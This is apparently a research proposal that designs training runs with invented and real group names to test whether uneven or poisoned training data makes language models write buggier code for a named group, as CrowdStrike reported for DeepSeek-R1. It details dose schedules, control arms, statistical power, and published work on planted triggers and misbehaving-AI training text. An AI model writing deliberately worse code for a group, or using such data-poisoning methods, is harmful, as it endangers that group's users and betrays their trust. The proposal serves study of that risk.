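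A developer could also remove politically sensitive text. CrowdStrike points to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a company might respond by removing all documents about Falun Gong. The model would then have even fewer code files from which to learn a bug rate. DeepSeek's filters could have had any of these effects.

### A plausible range

None of these studies measures how much worse the code near a group's name is, so any range depends on assumptions. The range here assumes that the group's files contain more bugs because beginners wrote more of them, not because somebody tampered with them, and that beginners' and experts' bug rates are roughly those in the invented example. If beginners wrote every file that mentions the group, 40% of those files would be buggy, compared with 20% of other files, and the odds ratio would be about 2.7. If beginners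 wrote the usual third, the odds ratio would be 1. Ordinary uneven data would then put the odds ratio between 1 and 2.7, which is equivalent to 20 to 40 bad files per hundred at a base rate of 20%.

The lower part of this range seems more likely, because a group would need an extreme mix of writers to reach the top. A group's code could be better than average, with an odds ratio below 1. A filter that treats the group's files differently could push the odds ratio above 2.7. So could deliberate tampering, especially if few existing files mention the name.

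Both estimates for Tibet fit within the range. The gap for the Islamic State, which requires an odds ratio of about 2.5, barely fits too, but there is probably too little public code near that name for a model to learn from.

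## A direct test with group names and buggy code

If ordinary uneven data gives a group between 20 and 40 buggy files per hundred, compared with 20 for everyone else, the obvious experiment is to train models on data with those rates and check whether they write worse code when a prompt names the group. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The open research needs listed by He and colleagues include controlled attribution, which means tracing faults in generated code to particular faults in the training data.

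### The nearest published experiment

The closest attempt is *Not all biases are equal*, a forum post about a course project. The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on prompts in which an invented user states their age, gender and location, then gives an opinion on a statement that is plainly true or false. In the age version, the training answers always agreed with young users and disagreed with old ones, regardless of who was right.

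The researcher then tested the model on prompts in which the young users were always wrong and the old users were always right. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the young users 56% of the time and with the old users 100% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 93% and 0%, so it gave false answers to nearly everyone. The model had learned to respond to age, the only one of the three traits in the prompt that mattered.

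In the training set, a user's age predicted whether the answer agreed with the user, but not whether it was correct. Users were right half the time, at random, so the answers were wrong about half the time for both young and old users. That is an odds ratio of 1, which means there was no quality gap between the groups.

When the researcher instead divided users by location, into the western and eastern hemispheres, the model agreed with users from the hemisphere it was supposed to oppose about 50% of the time, both before and after fine-tuning. The researcher suspects that the model had no existing bias to build on because people rarely write about hemispheres. If that is right, a few fine-tuning examples might change how a model treats a group with a familiar name more than one with an invented name.

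Experiments that did tie errors to a label, such as those by Shuieh et al. and Joshi et al., mostly used doses too far apart to help here.

### Writing the training text

The experimenter starts with a large set of small programs, each written in a correct version and a flawed version that do the same job in the same style. One program might look up a customer, with or without the database flaw from the Lhasa example. Another might average a list of invoices and either handle an empty list or crash on it. Some flaws should follow a fixed pattern and others should vary from program to program, since Krestnikov's models reproduced consistent errors more faithfully than random ones.

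Each file opens with a comment such as "order system for the Velmari cooperative". A program randomly assigns a dose to each invented name. For a name with 1,000 files and a dose of 25%, it picks 250 files at random and uses their flawed versions.

The group names should be made of common tokens and contain the same number of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found that models memorised strings containing rare tokens more easily, so a model might learn to link a name with rare tokens to bugs faster than a name with common ones.

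If every name had a dose of 20% or more, files with a named client would be worse on average than files without one, and the model could learn to write worse code whenever a client is named. To prevent this, some names should come with better code than usual. Doses of 0, 10, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40% average 20%, so only the particular name predicts code quality.

Doses of 50% and 100% are unrealistic, but they show whether a model can learn to link names with bad code at all. They belong in separate training runs, with names at the 20% dose included for comparison, because pairing a name with so much bad code could affect the code the model writes for other names.

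| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Dose, main runs | 0, 10, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40% |
| Dose, high-dose runs | 20, 50 and 100% |
| Code files per name | 100, 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Model size | About 180 million, 550 million and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Stage at which the names appear | Pretraining only, or fine-tuning only |

With ten names for each combination of dose and file count, the main runs need 270 names and about a million files, or 300 million tokens at 300 tokens per file. The experimenter adds as many files with no client name, 20% of them buggy. Real group names occur mostly outside code, so the experimenter also adds as many neutral articles that mention the names. The three sets together make up 3% of a training set of 30 billion tokens, and the rest is ordinary text and code.

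Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that a single training run can include ten experiments. They trained four models on text containing all ten, which altered 1.8% of the tokens. One of these models answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a similar model trained without the experiments.

They found no sign that the experiments affected one another, but they warn that this could happen when two experiments target similar behaviour. Experiments on 270 names with different bug rates certainly do. Their check for such interference would work here too. The experimenter takes a half-trained model, trains it briefly on only the files for the worst names, and sees whether its code for the 20% names gets worse.

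Models pretrained on data containing the names all then receive the same fine-tuning on sound code without invented names. In the fine-tuning condition, the names and their buggy files appear only during fine-tuning, with 100 or 1,000 files per name. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually strong traces in a model, so a gap learned that way may overstate the effect of ordinary pretraining.

### Control arms

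The same method can test the other explanations, using arms, which are sets of names that get the same treatment. These arms need their own runs. Each arm has ten names, and every name except the rare ones gets 10,000 files and 10,000 articles.

| Arm | Code with the name | Other text with the name | Explanation that predicts a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% buggy | Neutral articles | None |
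| Worse code | 30% buggy | Neutral articles | Uneven data |
| Hostile prose | 20% buggy | Hostile articles | Inferred badness |
| Instructions | 20% buggy | Neutral articles, plus statements that this client should get poor work | A directive |
| Rare name | 20% buggy, 10 files | 10 neutral articles | Rarity |

(A further set of names at 10% balances the worse-code arm and keeps the average at 20%.)

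In the hostile-prose arm, ten thousand normal code files teach the model that the group's code is normal, which could cancel anything it infers from the articles. The arm therefore needs a second version in which neither the group's name nor the neutral name it is compared with ever appears in code. A gap between the names only in this version would mean that a bad reputation affects a model's work when the model has no direct evidence about the group's code. This may be the case for real groups with few code files. The instructions arm needs the same second version.

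In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best precedent for estimating how much hostile text would be needed. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, including one whose training text was about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, with roughly 2,800 documents for each scenario. They then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action.

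On scenarios that the documents covered, harmful choices rose from 45% to 51%. On other scenarios the rate was 40% with or without the documents. After both models received the same fine-tuning, the one trained on the bad documents made fewer harmful choices than the other. Prose can therefore change what a model does, but this effect was modest, limited to the scenarios covered, and did not persist after fine-tuning. The hostile-prose arm also requires the model to make a longer inference, because the documents in this study described AI systems behaving badly, while an article that calls the Velmari criminals contains nothing about how to write software for them.

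The form of the text may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares ordinary documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content, all favourable to animals, to see which generalises better. A hostile-prose arm could include the same comparison.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) did the closest work to the instructions arm in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without giving it any examples of Pangolin's answers. When each description had only one wording, the model succeeded almost 0% of the time. When they wrote each description in 300 different ways, it often did what the description said. With only a tenth of the descriptions reworded, it still beat the 2% scored by a model without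 this fine-tuning. An instructions arm that repeated one sentence would therefore probably fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

This arm tests only written directives. A developer could also sabotage a group's code by fine-tuning a model on bad programs for that group, but the training data would then look just like accidental bad data at a dose of 100%. The two cases would differ only in the developer's intent, so no experiment on the resulting model could distinguish them.

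However, asking the model might reveal whether it has learned to do poor work for the Velmari. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), earlier researchers fine-tuned models on choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and some could then describe themselves as risky. A very small model probably couldn't report what it had learned in this way.

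The rare-name arm tests whether a name's rarity alone could produce a gap. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that some models are worse at predicting the names of poorer countries in factual sentences, probably because those names appear less often in their training text. That finding concerns factual knowledge rather than programming, so the gap in this arm should be close to zero. If it isn't, any comparison between a group with a common name and one with a rare name is suspect.

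### Which flaws appear

The experimenter can also choose which flaws go with each name. The code for half the worse-code names could have extra database flaws, and the code for the other half could have extra web pages that display a visitor's input without making it safe. Imitation predicts that the model's code for a name will contain mainly the kind of flaw paired with that name, while inferred badness gives no reason to expect one kind more than the other.

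Experimenters could then apply this test to finished models. If DeepSeek-R1's extra flaws for Tibet were mostly of one or two kinds, that would be evidence for imitation. A wide spread of flaws would be less informative, because Joshi and colleagues found that an agent's record on some tasks could affect a model's answers on others. Experimenters should also ask each model unrelated questions about its conduct, since Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only in response to prompts resembling the bad examples.

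### Judging the code

The test prompts ask for programs that do not occur in the training text. For models without fine-tuning, the group name goes in an opening comment, as in training. For fine-tuned models, it also goes in the system prompt, to test whether the association between the name and buggy code carries over to the kind of prompt CrowdStrike used.

Hidden unit tests show whether a program works. They are short programs that the model never sees, which run its code on chosen inputs and check the results. Security tests can work the same way. The replication attempt in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* included tasks such as finding a user by name or displaying a search term on a web page, each with one obvious flaw. A test can enter a database command as the username and check whether the database runs it. These tests don't need a language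 model as judge, so a judge's opinion of the group can't influence the score.

A static checker, which scans code without running it, can then look for other flaws. The experimenter should remove the group's name from the code before the scan and use a different tool from any used to choose the training files.

The results have to show how many programs are both secure and working, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. *SEEK* (2026) used CodeGuard+, a set of C and Python tasks, to test a way of giving models relevant security information. For Google's Gemma 4-31B, the share of secure programs rose by 16.6 percentage points, but the share that were secure and also passed their tests rose by only 12.8.

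Small models may also be too weak for the tasks. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026), three models tried to repair 203 vulnerable functions, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their code compiled. A group's name can hardly make such results worse. The replication attempt's 85% baseline had the same problem. The models' ranking also reversed when the researchers scored them with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution, so resemblance is a poor substitute for running the code. A pilot should select tasks simple enough that the control names get bad code about 20% of the time.

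The experimenter can also read off the probability that a model assigns to the sound and flawed versions of a program, which avoids sampling noise altogether. But this can't replace running the code, given the mismatch between the two in *Model See, Model Do?*

### How many programs to generate

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at 5% significance. This means that if the gap is real, they have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no gap, a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. For two independent sets of programs with bad-code rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each set is

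n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 22.8% against 27.2%, the narrower estimate of the Tibet gap in CrowdStrike's figures, it gives

n = 7.84 × (0.176 + 0.198) / 0.044² ≈ 1,500.

With CrowdStrike's 250 responses per wording, the chance of detecting a gap of that size is only about one in five.

The table gives the number of programs per name for several doses, against a 20% base rate. The last column assumes that models learn only 70% of the difference, roughly the slope in the earlier experiments with maths errors and low-quality functions.

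| Dose | Programs per name, full gap | Programs per name, 70% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 13,100 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 2,170 |
| 30% | 290 | 570 |
| 40% | 80 | 150 |
| 50% | 36 | 71 |

These numbers rest on the assumption that the programs are independent. Using the same tasks for both names cancels out differences in difficulty. However, the gap between the names can still vary from task to task, and more attempts at the same tasks don't average out that variation.

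Suppose that half the variation in outcomes comes from task difficulty, and that the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. Detecting the 4.4-point gap then takes the following:

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Programs per name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 5 | 192 | 960 |
| 30 | 66 | 1,980 |
| 100 | 49 | 4,900 |

With 40 tasks or fewer, no number of programs per task is enough. Detecting a 2-point gap takes at least about 196 tasks. It is therefore much better to write more tasks than to generate more programs for each one.

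Near-copies of a task don't count as new tasks. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) therefore counts each program template only once in one of its statistical tests, however many exam questions came from it. A researcher can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, as *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* does with functions. It draws functions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result, repeating this 2,000 times to see how much the result varies.

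Fitting a line through all the doses is more efficient than comparing two of them. Suppose a model writes 400 programs, two for each of 200 tasks, for each of the 90 names that have the same number of files. Chance adds about 2 points of error to each name's rate. Even if the names also differ by 3 points for reasons unrelated to dose, the slope of the line has a standard error of only 0.035. The slope would be 1 under calibrated imitation and 0 with no learning, so results from a single model would easily distinguish the two.

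### Why training runs are the unit

That precision applies to one trained model. The experiment tests whether training a model on worse code for a group makes it write worse code for that group, and each trained model counts as only one trial, however many programs it writes.

Suppose someone trains one model at a 25% dose and finds a 5-point gap in 100,000 programs. The gap in that model is real, but a second model, trained on the same text from a different random starting point (its training seed), might have no gap. Generating another 100,000 programs with the first model would not reveal this. The analysis therefore has to reduce each run to a single number, such as the slope of its line, and measure how much that number varies between runs.

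Krestnikov's results give a rough idea of how much runs vary. In a small invented world with 15 rules, models trained on random errors preferred the correct statement in 57.7% of pairs, with a spread of 1.7 points over four seeds. With consistent errors, the spread was 1.8 points. If the gap between two names varied by 1.7 points between runs, it would take about eight runs to detect an average gap of 2 points and about four to detect a gap of 5 points. The spread for code could be larger, so ten runs per condition is a sensible starting point. Each run should also use a new assignment of names to doses, because otherwise a quirk of one name could look like an effect of its dose.

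Tice and colleagues' error bars cover eight versions of the test prompt, not repeated training runs. The increase from 45% to 51% could therefore partly reflect chance variation in a single training run, although the drop to 9% in a model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems is surely too large for chance to explain.

Tice and colleagues had a good reason not to repeat the training, since each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an expensive Nvidia processor. Repetition is more practical with small models, because the compute needed rises roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens. Training the three sizes proposed here once each on 30 billion tokens should take about 350 hours in total. Ten seeds each for the main, high-dose and control-arm runs would take about 10,600 hours, roughly half the time of one run by Tice and colleagues. The real figure would be somewhat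 higher, because small models use such processors less efficiently and the estimate excludes fine-tuning.

### Real group names

Invented names such as the Velmari are enough to answer the causal question, but people ask models to write software for real groups. A real name brings associations that might strengthen the effect of bad code or outweigh it. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, found that attitudes towards social groups differed between models and could shift quickly when they fine-tuned the models on news.

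An experimenter can randomise the dose of buggy code paired with each name, though not the group's history. "Tibet" would appear with one dose in half the runs and another dose in the rest, while all other text about Tibet stayed the same. Comparing the two sets of runs removes Tibet's existing associations from the estimate. They would remain in a comparison of Tibet with Norway at equal doses, where a gap could come from any difference between the two names.

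Existing code that mentions the group would dilute the dose, so the experimenter has to count those files first.

The ethical objection is that this arm could deliberately produce models that do worse work for a persecuted minority. If such a model or its training set became public, someone could use it or copy the method. The harm is realistic, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists CrowdStrike's finding in its entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) because insecure or faulty code could endanger the groups concerned.

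Much of the risk could be avoided by making only 10% or 20% of the examples for each real name buggy, so that no group gets worse code than the base rate. If models write better code for a name at 10% than for the same name at 20%, the share of buggy examples tied to that name affects the code they write for it. This test relies on a lower share of buggy examples improving the code, as well as a higher share making it worse, which the experiments with invented names would already have tested.

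An experimenter could also avoid writing hostile articles about real people by removing existing ones from the training data and checking whether a gap shrinks. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from one model's training set, harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%, a larger change than adding bad documents produced. Removing hostile articles about a group would also make its name rarer in the data, so a comparison run should remove the same number of neutral articles about the group.

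Even so, I would not be the only reader to ask whether the arm is worth it.

The arm with invented names should run first. If it shows no gap at realistic doses, there is little reason to run the arm with real names.

### What the results would mean

A gap that grows with the dose between 20% and 40% would show that ordinary uneven data can make a model's code worse for a group. The slope would then determine how uneven the data has to be. At a slope of 0.7, a 4.4-point gap needs a dose about 6 points above the base rate, which is easy to imagine in real training data. At a slope of 0.1, the same gap needs a dose 44 points above the base rate, which is hard to imagine in real data.

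Gaps in several arms are quite possible, since a model could both imitate bad code and react to hostile prose. Another set of names with both 30% buggy code and hostile articles would show whether the two effects simply add or reinforce each other. If a gap appears after pretraining but disappears after fine-tuning, uneven pretraining data would be a poor explanation for a gap in a finished model that had similar fine-tuning.

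A null result is informative only if the same models show a gap in the high-dose runs. Otherwise they may be unable to connect a name with code quality. Suppose they do show a gap, but the slope at realistic doses averages zero over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The 95% range for the average slope is then about −0.07 to +0.07. At the top of that range, a 4.4-point gap would need a dose roughly 60 points above the base rate. For models of that size and kind, this would rule out modest differences in the training code as the cause of a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported, but not inferred badness, a directive, or a large amount of planted bad code.

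### From small models to large ones

DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any model in this design, and its developer trained it to reason before answering. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their changes to the training text generally grew with model size. Some effects appeared at 179 million parameters, including a planted trigger that made the model reveal its prompt, but an improvement in mathematical reasoning appeared only at 546 million parameters and above. The smallest models could therefore show no gap while larger ones do, so the design tests three sizes and looks at the trend.

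The explanations also involve behaviors that differ in how hard they are for a model to learn. To imitate worse code, a model only has to learn how often flaws follow a name. To follow a written instruction without having seen examples of anyone following it, a model has to turn a description into behavior, and Berglund and colleagues found that larger models did this better. Inferring from hostile articles that a group should get bad code may be harder still. A small model might therefore show a gap in code quality in the worse-code arm and none in the others, even if inferred badness explains DeepSeek-R1's behavior.

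Fine-tuning a larger open model on the hostile articles and the instructions would make the comparison fairer and would cost much less than pretraining one. The larger model would already have been trained on a great deal of real text about despised groups and how people treat them. Inferred badness may depend on this knowledge, and a small model trained on 30 billion tokens may lack it.
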